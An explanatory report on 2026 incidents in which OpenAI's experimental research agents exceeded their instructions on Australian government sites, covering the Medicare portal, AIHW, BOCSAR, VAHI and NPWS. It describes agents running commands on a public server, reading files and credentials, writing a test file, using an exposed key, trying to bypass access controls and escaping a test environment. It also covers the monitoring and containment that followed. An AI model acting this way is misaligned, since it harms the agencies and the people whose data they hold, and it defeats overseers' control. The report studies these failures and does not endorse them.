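# Australian government websites accessed by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026

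## What OpenAI's agents were doing on government websites

In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents went beyond their instructions on at least five Australian government websites. OpenAI was training and testing the agents internally and had given them research questions to answer. Two of the sites are federal: the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia, and the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), the national health statistics agency. The other three belong to state agencies: the Crime Mapping Tool of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (BOCSAR), the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information (VAHI), and the fire-history application of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service (NPWS). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare intrusion public in late September. OpenAI apologised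 on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which covers all of these agencies except the NPWS. The incident on the fire-history site became public on 2 October. OpenAI says it has found no sign that its agents obtained anyone's medical or crime records.

Australia is a federation, so the sites belong to different governments. The federal government runs Medicare, the universal health insurance scheme, and compiles national health statistics. Each of the six states has its own parliament, premier and public service, and manages its own police, public hospitals and parks. NPWS, despite the word "national" in its name, is a New South Wales agency. Each state is therefore responsible for securing its own websites and investigating incidents on them. After OpenAI reported the fire-history incident, the NSW Premier's Department announced it, and the state's environment department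 and cyber security agency began assessing the damage, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026).

### Research questions as training tasks

An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, such as a search or a few lines of code. Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. This cycle may repeat many times before the model gives a final answer. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which produces only text, an agent can generate traffic to real servers. A practice exercise in OpenAI's research environment could therefore send requests to a computer in Australia.

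*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's description of the exercise. The company draws tasks from a collection of research questions on many subjects, which it wrote to resemble the detailed questions users ask. It wants its models to get better at finding, interpreting and analysing public information, and they are supposed to work from published statistics. The question that led to the Medicare site was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

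Training uses the results of such questions to change the model, while evaluation uses them only to measure it. Both happen on a very large scale. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based largely on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI later reviewed billions of runs, far too many for staff to read even a small fraction as they happened.

OpenAI has said only that its models were trying to look up answers and statistics for questions about Australia. They probably went to these particular agencies because only government bodies compile figures such as spending on skin medicines by community, crime by suburb, or the fire history of a park. Agencies also tend to publish such figures through interactive tools, where a visitor chooses a region and a year from menus and the server builds a table. An agent looking for one number will therefore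 often find a tool that could produce it but no page that lists it.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that over the same summer, OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without their trainers' authorisation.

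### Why an agent keeps going

OpenAI says that in the Medicare case the model had difficulty finding the figure and then "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". According to the company, the model was still looking for the original figure when it went through technical information and source code on the service. On this account, the model kept its goal but pursued it by unauthorised means. News reports have freely used the phrase "rogue agent", which suggests a system that had dropped its task for some purpose of its own. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's label is "misaligned model activity", meaning conduct that departs from what the developer intended.

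This does not explain why difficulty finding a statistic would lead a model to break into a server, when a person would usually report that the statistic is unavailable.

The common answer is an inference from how companies generally train agents, and it goes further than OpenAI's own explanation. In reinforcement learning, the standard method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the grader checks only whether the final number is right, an attempt that stops at "not available" scores nothing, while one that finds the number by an unintended route scores as well as one that used the intended route. Over many rounds, the model picks up habits that tend to work, such as trying another source, looking at the code behind the page, or changing a request and sending it again.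 Most of these habits are harmless and are what a developer wants from a research tool. But they can also get past deliberate access restrictions, and a grader that checks only the answer does not distinguish between the two uses.

The order of events gives some support for this. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from AIHW, then moved on to the Medicare service. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that agents can "keep pursuing an objective when the obvious route is blocked". Nahum was commenting from outside on recent incidents at both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, so the remark is informed opinion about agents in general, not a finding about this one.

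The reward explanation is plausible, probably the most plausible one available, but it is not established. OpenAI usually writes "training and evaluation" as one phrase, but the spokesperson quoted by ABC News placed the Australian activity in "an internal evaluation". If that wording is exact, nothing in those runs rewarded the model for persistence, and the habit must have come from earlier training or from a capable model taking its instructions very literally. Choosing between these possibilities would require details of how OpenAI trained the model and scored its answers.

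### The model used for the Medicare task

OpenAI describes the model that entered the Medicare service as experimental and internal only. The company did not intend to release it, and ran it without the full set of safeguards that its public products have. Such safeguards usually include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting what its tools can do. It is unclear from OpenAI's description which of these were missing. A public model might not have behaved well on the same task either, since many safeguards exist to stop users from asking for harmful things, and the request here, for a health statistic, was harmless.

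The description applies to the Medicare task. The company refers to a model for BOCSAR and NPWS and to "OpenAI agents" for VAHI and AIHW, so it is unclear whether the same system was involved in all of them.

### Six technical terms

OpenAI's list of what its agents did and obtained uses terms that most readers don't use every day. The last column of this table is based on OpenAI's descriptions of the sites, as Gibson reports them.

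| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Where it arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | The interface through which a program requests data from a server | A phone's weather app fetches the forecast from a weather service | BOCSAR's Crime Mapping Tool |
| Credential, or access key | A password, token or code that a system accepts as permission | The PIN for a bank card | An exposed key to VAHI's reporting system |
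| Access control | Any technical measure that limits who can reach a system or its data | The login screen in front of an online bank account | AIHW, where attempts to bypass controls failed |
| Website metadata | Information about a site or page, as distinct from its content | The "last updated" date on a web page | BOCSAR |
| Application configuration | The settings that determine how a program runs | The language and privacy settings on a phone | BOCSAR; VAHI's reporting configuration |
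| Aggregate statistics | Totals, rates or averages for groups, with no row for any individual | A class's average exam mark | Services Australia, VAHI and AIHW |

### Four things that "access" can mean

Ministers, journalists and OpenAI all use the word "access" for four quite different acts. Headlines replace it with "hack" or "breach".

Reading a public page is the simplest kind of access, since the server sends the page to anyone who follows a link to it. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) case was partly of this kind. OpenAI says its agents used other companies' browsing and download services to retrieve aggregate statistics from the agency's website and elsewhere.

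Many pages, though, contain no data of their own. When a visitor opens a page with a chart, code in the page requests the figures separately through an API. An agent can skip the page and query the API directly, and it can change the request to ask for another year, a smaller area, or a table that the page never displays. Depending on how the owner built the service, such requests can return data that isn't public. At AIHW the agents queried chart data directly, and OpenAI believes that what they downloaded was public anyway. The technique at NPWS was much the same, but OpenAI told ABC News that its model's queries "went beyond its intended use" of the fire-history service and gathered summary statistics that the service did not offer to the public.

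Using a key found on the site goes a step further, because a key is a form of permission that somebody has to have granted. Some websites deliberately send a key to every visitor's browser because the page cannot load its data without one. According to OpenAI, BOCSAR's mapping tool works this way, supplying the credentials for the requests that a browser makes. Other websites expose a key by accident. OpenAI's agents found an exposed key to VAHI's system and used it. The company says it is unclear how far the information should have been accessible, because that depends on VAHI's policies. A working key is poor evidence that its owner wanted strangers to use it, but it is still some evidence, at least where the site gives everyone the same key.

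Making the server run commands is the most serious of the four. In the other three cases, the server does what its programmers built it to do, even if for a visitor they didn't expect. A visitor who can run commands of their choosing is no longer limited to the requests the server was built to accept. They may be able to list the server's files, read its source code or write new files. Of the five sites, OpenAI reports this only for the Medicare service, where its model needed no account or password.

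### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The review identified the first four Australian sites in mid-August, about two months after the agents accessed them, which suggests that the company's monitoring caught little in June.

The main change since then is to internet access. OpenAI said in a September statement that it had blocked live access in the research environments concerned and now served web pages from stored copies. In October it announced that its most advanced models in general would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 23 October 2026). They use a stored version of the web instead (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training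 of advanced AI models*, 2026).

An agent can read a page from a stored copy. Provided the block holds, it cannot query live data, try a working key or command a machine, which are the other three kinds of access, because no request reaches the agency's server. The protection also sits outside the model, so it does not depend on the model behaving well. Nahum had called for this, arguing that nobody should rely on the thing they are containing to contain itself. Some of the questions that agents went to government sites to answer will presumably be harder to answer from copies, because nobody can store every table that an interactive tool might generate.

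However, blocks can fail. ABC News notes that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment in an earlier incident and reached the open internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI said in November that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI has therefore added monitoring. It says its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff to review it urgently. This is the company's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders would be. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had also made incident reporting immediate and set up an "immediate intervention" system for agents found capable of unauthorised actions, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures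 in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. By 18 November, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involves tools. That would have included the June research tasks.

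## The Medicare statistics portal and the federal health statistics agency

Services Australia pays Medicare benefits on behalf of the federal government. It also runs Centrelink, the welfare payments program, so most Australian households deal with it at some point. A separate department makes health policy, although *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the Services Australia site as the health department's. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, is responsible for Services Australia.

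Services Australia needs a good deal of personal information to pay people. Patients can claim back some or all of a doctor's fee, and according to the Australian Department of Health's *Strengthening Medicare Integrity* (2026), those who want the practice to submit the claim may have to register their bank account details with the agency. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, by contrast, publishes totals that anyone can access.

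Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes a portal where anonymous visitors could get statistics on Medicare benefits, pharmaceutical benefits, immunisation, organ donation and related programs. They could download the figures as CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open. Services Australia said the portal was for researchers, journalists, health professionals and the general public. An archived page from 2015 shows that visitors could create a report by entering a Medicare item number (the code for a particular medical service) and choosing a period and a region. The report could split the results by age range and gender, but only as counts, percentages and per-person figures.

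Guests could submit requests through the form without logging in. The form had also been around for a long time, as the portal still used the web domain of the Department of Human Services, which became Services Australia in February 2020. The old domain is only weak evidence that the software was old, because software can be replaced without changing the address.

### Whether the portal was separate from patients' claims

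People have to sign in elsewhere to see or send their own Medicare documents. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* mentions a service for uploading documents inside the Medicare online account and myGov, the government's sign-in site for individuals. There was no reason to identify visitors to the statistics portal, because they all got the same totals.

A reporting site and a claims system can have separate points of entry and still be connected. Medicare totals come from claims, and a reporting site commonly gets them in one of two ways. The owner can copy finished totals to the site at intervals, or let the site query the underlying records and add them up on request. An intruder on the reporting server would find totals in the first case, but might find a path to the records in the second.

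Officials' statements fit better with a portal that held copied totals. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, and said the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the Services Australia network. Gallagher told reporters that the government had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, which makes most sense if the portal had its own store of data. So the portal was probably separate from the systems that hold patients' records. But these statements describe what happened to the data, and officials made them while the investigation was still under way. They are weaker evidence than a description of how Services Australia had connected its machines.

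### The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare

The AIHW compiles statistics on subjects such as hospitals, disease and health spending. It uses records from hospitals, state governments and federal programs, so it holds much more data than it publishes. Its website offers reports, downloadable tables and interactive charts, and is a sensible first place to look for information on Australian health spending. Statistics are the AIHW's main purpose, whereas Services Australia publishes them as a by-product of paying benefits.

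### The question about skin medicines

The figure that the agent was looking for, government spending per person on skin medicines in Victorian communities, is simple to calculate. The federal government subsidises many prescriptions through its Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme. A researcher would decide which subsidised medicines count as skin treatments, add up what the government paid for them in each community, and divide by the number of residents:

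spending per person = subsidies for skin medicines in the community ÷ residents of the community

In a made-up town of 20,000 people where those subsidies came to $300,000 a year, the answer would be $15 per person.

The question was probably hard to answer because it asked about "communities". Agencies readily publish spending for whole states, but figures for small areas are scarcer, partly because agencies often withhold small counts that could identify people. An agent could therefore find plenty of information about skin medicines in Victoria without finding the number the question asked for. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI has said only that the model had difficulty obtaining the information.

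OpenAI explained that the question came from its collection of practice tasks. Early accounts had given the impression that the company wanted the figure for itself, and four days before the explanation Albanese told reporters he assumed there were commercial reasons for looking into how much the government spent on particular medicines. OpenAI trains models to sell access to them, so its interest was commercial in that wider sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said anything to suggest that a customer was waiting for the answer.

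### What happened at the AIHW

According to OpenAI's account of the AIHW, which Gibson reproduces, the agents failed at part of what they attempted but did collect statistics, partly through other companies' browsing and download services. Such a service visits a web page for a customer and passes back the content. Developers often give these services to agents because they turn a cluttered page into clean text. The website receives a visit from the service rather than the customer, so the AIHW would have had trouble recognising OpenAI's agents in its traffic records. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the agents used these services routinely or because a direct request had failed.

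The failed part consisted of separate "attempts to bypass access controls". OpenAI does not identify the controls. They may have been a block on automated visitors, which many websites apply to pages that any person can read, or a login protecting material that the institute had chosen not to make public. Information Age, drawing on the documents that Gallagher tabled in parliament in November, describes the target as "non-public medical data", which fits a login better. That phrase could cover patients' records, but the target was more likely statistics, because one patient's record would not help answer a question about average spending across a community.

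It is also uncertain whether the agent that failed at the AIHW was the one that entered the Medicare portal. Information Age describes one agent moving from the first site to the second, but OpenAI's description of the Medicare task does not mention the AIHW. Both accounts can be true if the agent that went on to the portal was one of several that visited the AIHW.

Ministers' remarks somewhat support the order of events. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent turned to "misaligned behavior" when it was denied information. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, summarises Albanese as saying that the agent tried different techniques before it got in. Both politicians presumably relied on briefings that drew on OpenAI's records, so their agreement with the tabled documents is weaker evidence than it seems.

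### Why OpenAI did not tell the AIHW sooner

*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the AIHW on 24 September, two weeks after it notified Services Australia. OpenAI's review had found both cases in mid-August. The company evidently did not think at first that it needed to disclose the AIHW case.

OpenAI's description of the case suggests its likely reasoning. The downloaded material appeared to be public, the attempts on the access controls had failed, and OpenAI found "no system compromise". Judged by harm to the website's owner, there was little to report, because the AIHW had no vulnerability to fix and no lost data to trace. Public websites also receive failed break-in attempts all the time, and their owners would be overwhelmed if they were notified of every one.

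That standard has a weakness when the visitor is an experimental AI agent, because whether an attempt succeeds depends on the website as much as on the agent. If the same agent did visit both sites, it behaved at the AIHW much as it did at the Medicare portal an hour or a few minutes later, but the AIHW had stronger controls. The failure is therefore as informative as the success about what the model was inclined to do. The AIHW also had a practical reason to want to know about the attempts, since it could have checked for itself whether they had failed.

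OpenAI may have come round to this view during September. According to the Associated Press story, in the week before Albanese's announcement the company introduced a framework for disclosing "misalignment" that covers cases where models acted without authorisation. Because the framework is concerned with conduct, it would cover the failed attempts at the AIHW. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet about a second federal health agency once Albanese's announcement had put the Medicare case in the news. It notified the institute that same day.

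### 18 June or 19 June

According to the tabled documents, the Medicare intrusion happened at around 4 to 5am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. That was between 11am and noon on Thursday 18 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese, who was speaking in New York, dated the access to 18 June, which is also correct because it was still Thursday there.

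The Associated Press story gives a third date, 18 July. OpenAI and the press conference transcript both place the incident in June, so "July" is almost certainly a mistake.

The same time difference affects other dates. Albanese's office dates his press conference 24 September, but *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) is dated 23 September, which was still the date in New York. Novaknown's figure of 84 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's email to Services Australia is slightly too high because it counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

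### How a public form came to run commands

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that the model could command the server without logging in, through the interface that visitors use to request reports.

A reporting tool takes the values a user enters in a form and returns the matching data. It should treat whatever the user enters only as values. If it instead carries out instructions typed into a field, a user can make it open and copy files it was not meant to release. The user can do this through the public form, without breaking through a login or using someone else's credentials, because the fault is in how the tool handles input.

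A visitor to a statistics website chooses options such as a region or a year, and a program on the server uses them to build a table. If the program does not treat these choices purely as data, a specially written request may cause the server to run part of the request as a command. Security specialists call this remote code execution and usually rank it among the most serious website flaws, especially where the attacker does not need to log in. OpenAI's email describes a result of this kind but does not explain exactly how it happened.

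Such a flaw does not necessarily give an intruder control of everything, because commands normally run with the permissions of the program that received them. What an intruder can take therefore depends partly on the owner's precautions. If a reporting program has access to its own tables and little else, an intruder who takes it over can do little more than read those tables. A less cautious owner may also let the program read settings, code and passwords belonging to other parts of the system.

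Gallagher's description matches the email. She said OpenAI had advised that an agent "had accessed infrastructure behind the public-facing" portal. On the day of the announcement, before the technical details were public, Novaknown asked whether the model had merely used a public reporting service as designed. It had not, because it started with the public service and then accessed the infrastructure behind it.

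### What the model read, retrieved and wrote

OpenAI's email and its later post together give this list:

- program files and settings, of which the model read portions
- source code for the service
- technical information about the system
- a list of files on the server
- aggregate statistics
- credentials
- at least one file that the model created on the server

Most of the list is consistent with OpenAI's account that the model was still looking for the original figure. Source code shows how a reporting tool calculates its tables and where it gets the data. A list of files shows which datasets exist, and settings often record where a program's database is and how to connect to it. All three could help someone find a statistic that the menus do not offer. The created file is less obviously useful, but creating a small file and reading it back is a common way to check that commands work.

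Someone mapping the system to steal from it later would collect much the same things, so the list alone cannot establish what the model was trying to do. A transcript of the model's steps would be better evidence, and OpenAI should have a complete one because an agent exchanges text with its tools. OpenAI offered in its email to give Services Australia supporting evidence, but the tabled correspondence that Information Age quotes does not make clear whether this included the transcript.

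The list also omits whether the model found its answer. The model retrieved aggregate statistics, which Information Age describes as both public and non-public data, but OpenAI has not said whether they included spending on skin medicines.

### Four accounts in eighteen days

OpenAI described the intrusion three times in September, first in a private email and then twice in public, and Albanese described it once. The table compares the wording of the email as quoted by Information Age, the first public statement as reported by Novaknown and Compton, Albanese's remarks as reported by his office and Novaknown, and OpenAI's post as reproduced by Gibson. OpenAI dates the post 28 September, though most reports of it appeared on the 29th. A dash means the reported wording does not cover the point.

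| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | OpenAI's first public statement, 24 September | Albanese, 24 September | OpenAI's post, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | The server carried out the model's instructions | — | "Unauthorised access" to the portal | The model ran commands |
| Internal files | Portions of program files and settings, and a list of files | Internal file names | Public and non-public files | Internal files and source code |
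| Statistics | — | Aggregate health statistics | — | Aggregate statistics |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | — | — | The model retrieved credentials |
| Files written | A small test file | — | Files on an internal server | The model wrote files |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access | No sign of access to personal information so far | No access to individual records |
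| Lasting effects | No evidence of deleted data or ongoing access | — | No broader compromise, on current evidence | — |

The four accounts agree about patients' records but differ on what else happened. OpenAI's first public account is the narrowest. Its phrase "internal file names" suggests that the model saw only a directory listing. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the files, and that it had reached them by making the server execute its commands. The public statement was not false, because OpenAI said that its list "included" the two items and that the review was continuing, but it would have left readers thinking the incident was much less serious than it was.

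### The written files

For a few days in September, Albanese and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether the model had written anything. Albanese said it had "engaged in writing files as well to the internal server", but OpenAI's public statement did not mention writing. Novaknown reasonably concluded at the time that the allegation was the most serious-sounding part of the story and had the least independent support.

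The disagreement disappeared once the email came out, because OpenAI had itself reported on 10 September, before Albanese spoke, that a file had been written. OpenAI repeated this in its post of 28 September. Albanese did not need independent findings to make the claim, since he could have taken it from the email or from the technical briefing that officials held with OpenAI on 22 September. Gallagher said that until that briefing, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

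A smaller difference is that the email describes one small test file, while Albanese and the post refer to "files". OpenAI may have found more as its review went on, or the plural may be loose wording. Stanciuc goes further than any of the four accounts in writing that the model "left its own files behind". OpenAI has said that the model wrote files but not what happened to them afterwards. Stanciuc may well be right, however, because according to the email there was no evidence that the model had deleted data, and the files would have stayed in place unless someone deleted them.

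Writing to a server is more serious than reading from it because a file can change how the system behaves. An intruder may leave a program that lets them return later. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had "established ongoing access", and a small test file would not give it such access. The later, vaguer reference to multiple files makes it harder to be sure that all of them were equally harmless.

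### The credentials

In the email, OpenAI reported that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials, but in the post it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The list gives no reason for the change.

The technology news site iTnews immediately picked up on the word "credentials", putting it in quotation marks in the headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. A line beneath the headline suggests that the credentials may explain the government's alarm. That would fit the timing if officials learned about them at the briefing on 22 September, two days before Albanese went public, but not if OpenAI found them only afterwards. Neither side has said which happened.

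The simplest explanation is that OpenAI looked again and found more. The email described what the review had found up to then, and on 24 September the company still described the review as ongoing. The credentials may well have been in material the email had already listed. Programmers commonly store a database password in the settings of the program that uses it and sometimes, against advice, in the source code. A model that reads such a file retrieves the password even if it wasn't searching for one. A first examination of the run could easily have recorded "settings" and missed the credentials inside them.

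Another possibility is that the email and OpenAI's post use "credentials" differently. The email mentions credentials alongside patient-level records and personal information, so its writer may have meant only people's usernames and passwords. The word also covers keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other. Stanciuc assumes the first meaning in referring to "login credentials", but OpenAI's post uses the word "credentials" without qualification.

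Both explanations reflect somewhat poorly on OpenAI. Its security team had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August, so it had about four weeks to examine a single run before it wrote to Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had delayed notifying anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Yet the email was still wrong, or at best misleading, about one of the facts Services Australia most needed.

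It mattered because an agency told that no credentials were involved has less reason to act quickly. When an intruder may have seen a password, the usual response is to change it immediately and check whether anybody has used it. Information Age reports that Services Australia had begun repairs and "security hardening" by 14 September, which may have included changing passwords as a precaution.

The actions that OpenAI lists do not include using any of the retrieved credentials. Albanese's statement that there was no broader compromise also suggests that they were not used. However, he made it four days before OpenAI publicly disclosed that credentials had been retrieved, and its reliability depends on what investigators knew at the time.

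### What Australian investigators have confirmed

Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. In an ordinary break-in, the intruder has the best records and does not share them. OpenAI had the transcript of the run and a reason to cooperate, so relying on it is less of a problem here. But it also had an interest in how the incident looked, and its accounts in September were inconsistent, so confirmation from the Australian side is useful.

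Services Australia has confirmed that the vulnerability OpenAI reported existed. Its cyber security team began testing the report on 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day with help from its penetration testers, specialists who attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The result means that the model could have done what OpenAI described, but it does not show which files the model took.

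That was a question for the forensic investigation that Albanese announced on 24 September, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the federal cyber security agency. Investigators would normally compare the server's records of requests and file changes with OpenAI's transcript. Agreement between them would be strong evidence, because the two organisations made their records separately. The server's records might also show whether anybody else had used the same flaw, which OpenAI's records cannot. The flaw existed before the model found it, on a site open to the public. The government was still reviewing the breach on 6 October, when Kwon appeared before the committee.

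### "Not super-sophisticated"

Kwon told the committee that the breach of Services Australia was "not super-sophisticated" and, in the same sentence, admitted that the company's response "was not good enough". The first remark could be read as an attempt to play down the incident. It also implies that the portal was easy to break into, which reflects poorly on Services Australia.

Marles, speaking for the government, had already said something similar. He compared the information to something behind a fence that was not "particularly high", which the agent had scaled without anyone asking it to. This makes Kwon's assessment more believable, because a minister gains nothing by belittling the government's own defences. Marles also described the information as not particularly sensitive, and may have seen that as a reason for the weak protection. But the protected material included credentials,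 so the defences had to be strong enough for those too.

The portal's flaw took little skill to exploit, yet it let a stranger run commands on a government server. The simple method makes the flaw more serious, because more people and more agents could have used it. Kwon drew the same conclusion and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, since others might deliberately do what happened here by accident.

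Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach before OpenAI emailed the government about it. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without that email. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that the biggest lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the incident, although the government did not detect it itself.

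## The New South Wales and Victorian state websites

OpenAI said its agents sent requests to services that supply data to pages on the three state websites, and that the services returned material visitors do not normally see. It said the agents did not run commands on the sites, as its model had on the Medicare portal. Either the agents bypassed a restriction on this material, or the agencies had unknowingly left it accessible.

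The technical details about BOCSAR and VAHI come only from OpenAI, in the few sentences about each site that Gibson reproduces. The evidence about the NPWS is a little better because both OpenAI and the New South Wales government have made statements about what happened.

### BOCSAR's crime map

BOCSAR compiles police and court records into counts, rates and trends. Its Crime Mapping Tool shows some of these figures on a map. Visitors choose an offence, a place and a period to see how many incidents the police recorded and whether the number is rising or falling. They do not need to sign in, since the figures do not identify victims or offenders.

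The map has no login, but its page has to request its figures from a data service. That service is often a general product that other customers use for private data, so it may reject any request without a credential. It would be impractical for an agency to make every member of the public register, so it can create one credential for the map and have the page give a copy to each visitor's browser.

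Anyone who uses the map can see a credential like this, because the browser sends it and browsers let users inspect what they send. The credential is still useful to its owner, who can measure how much traffic comes from the map, slow down a visitor who makes thousands of requests a minute, or cancel the credential if somebody abuses it. The owner can also limit its permissions to reading crime figures.

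Those permissions keep the rest of the system private. A server has to check that a credential is genuine (authentication) and that its holder is allowed to have the particular thing they request (authorisation). If the owner sets up authentication carefully but gives the credential broad permissions, every visitor to the public page can access parts of the system that the page never uses. The mistake is easy to miss because the page still works and requests only crime figures.

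### What BOCSAR's system returned

OpenAI says its model was researching public crime statistics when it made API and website metadata requests through the tool. The system returned application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata.

Websites routinely send everyone who opens a map the parts of its configuration that a browser needs to draw it, such as the list of offences for a menu or the address that supplies suburb boundaries. Metadata is often public too, because browsers and search engines use it. If the model had received only these settings and metadata, OpenAI might have had little to report.

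The jobs and logs are harder to explain. A job is usually a task that a server runs in the background, such as loading the latest police figures, and a log is a record of what the server did and what went wrong. Staff need both to keep the tool working, but the public does not need them to look up burglaries. One innocent explanation is that some mapping software treats a visitor's slow request as a job and lets the browser check its progress. However, OpenAI's word "operational" seems to fit the agency's own maintenance better, so the most likely explanation is that the credential had wider permissions than the map required. This is an inference, because OpenAI's short description does not say what permissions the credential had.

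It is also unclear why the model requested the maintenance logs, which were unlikely to contain a crime rate. It may have asked for whatever the API could provide in case something led to the figure. OpenAI has not said whether the model found the figure or did anything with the logs.

According to OpenAI, the model did not access individuals' crime records, but logs can contain other sensitive information. They often include staff usernames or visitors' internet addresses, and can help an attacker by showing, for example, which software a server runs and where it fails. Someone would have to read the BOCSAR logs to know whether they contain any of this.

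### Chris Minns on the BOCSAR incident

The New South Wales government said in September that the OpenAI incidents had affected BOCSAR, Xinhua reports. 观察者网's *OpenAI模型又闯祸，澳政府机构再遭入侵* (2026) gives a Chinese translation of comments the state's premier, Chris Minns, made at the time. Minns found it worrying that an AI agent might break through limits on its own initiative even when people had told it not to do certain things. He did not think OpenAI was a malicious company or had been trying to steal secrets, but the AI had done it anyway. He called this the power of AI and a problem that people have to confront.

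Minns's view of OpenAI's motives fits the company's account, in which a research task about public statistics went wrong. As premier of a state whose government website was involved, he had no obvious reason to be generous to it.

The remark about limits fits BOCSAR less well. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer research questions from published statistics, but it has not described any specific instruction that the model violated at BOCSAR. It also has not described a technical limit that the model overcame, since the tool supplied the credentials. Minns may have been thinking of the Medicare portal, which dominated the news that week, or of AI agents in general.

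### VAHI's reporting system

VAHI measures how well Victoria's health system performs. The state government set it up in 2017 after a cluster of baby deaths at a hospital near Melbourne led to a review, which criticised how the health department monitored safety. The agency publishes figures such as waiting times and the results of patient surveys about care, and prepares more detailed reports for hospital boards and managers. A VAHI statistic may therefore be public or meant for a limited audience, even if it contains no information about any individual.

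OpenAI says its agents used the exposed key to retrieve "reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics" from VAHI's system. The company does not name the survey. Aggregate statistics from a patient survey might include the share of people at a hospital who rated their care as good. Reporting configuration would be the settings for reporting such results, such as which questions and hospitals appear, and may include rules for hiding results when very few people answered.

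The agents that accessed VAHI were more likely working on a different question about health in Victoria than on the skin-medicines task that led agents to the Medicare portal. That task also concerned Victorian communities, but OpenAI does not connect it to VAHI, and a survey would be an unlikely place to find figures on government spending on medicines.

OpenAI has not said where its agents found the key. Keys that an owner creates for its own programs typically become exposed through carelessness. A developer may write a key into a page's code to make a chart load, forgetting that every visitor's browser receives that code. Developers may also leave a private settings file publicly readable on a server, or post code publicly with the key still in it.

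A key can also be visible because the owner wants visitors to use it, as at BOCSAR. Some reporting products give a public dashboard a key that can only read the published results. In the page's code, that key may look the same as one a developer left there by mistake. Trying the key shows whether it works and what it returns, but not whether the owner meant it to be public.

This is presumably why OpenAI says that how accessible the information should have been depends on VAHI's policies. That is reasonable, since OpenAI does not know what the key was for, but it is also convenient, because it leaves VAHI to establish whether the agents did anything they shouldn't have. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty itself by saying publicly where the agents found the key and whether the same survey results appear on VAHI's ordinary pages.

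The Victorian government does not appear to have answered the question publicly. If VAHI created the key for a public dashboard and limited it to published results, the agents merely reached public information in an unusual way. If VAHI created it for hospital staff or one of its own programs, the agents used a key meant for someone else. VAHI may also have meant the key for the public but given it access to more than it had published. The system returned configuration data, which is slight evidence for this last possibility, although a browser may need some configuration data to display a report, as at BOCSAR.

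OpenAI says that its agents did not access individual medical records or "identifiable survey responses". This denial does not cover anonymous individual responses, but the agents probably did not obtain those either, because OpenAI describes the survey statistics they retrieved as aggregate.

### The NPWS fire-history application

The NPWS manages national parks and other reserves in New South Wales. It fights bushfires there and lights controlled fires, known as prescribed burns, to remove dry vegetation that could fuel a larger fire. Both jobs require good records of which land has burnt and when. The state already publishes much of this information, including maps of past wildfires and prescribed burns that anyone can download.

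The fire-history application belongs to the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water, which includes the NPWS.

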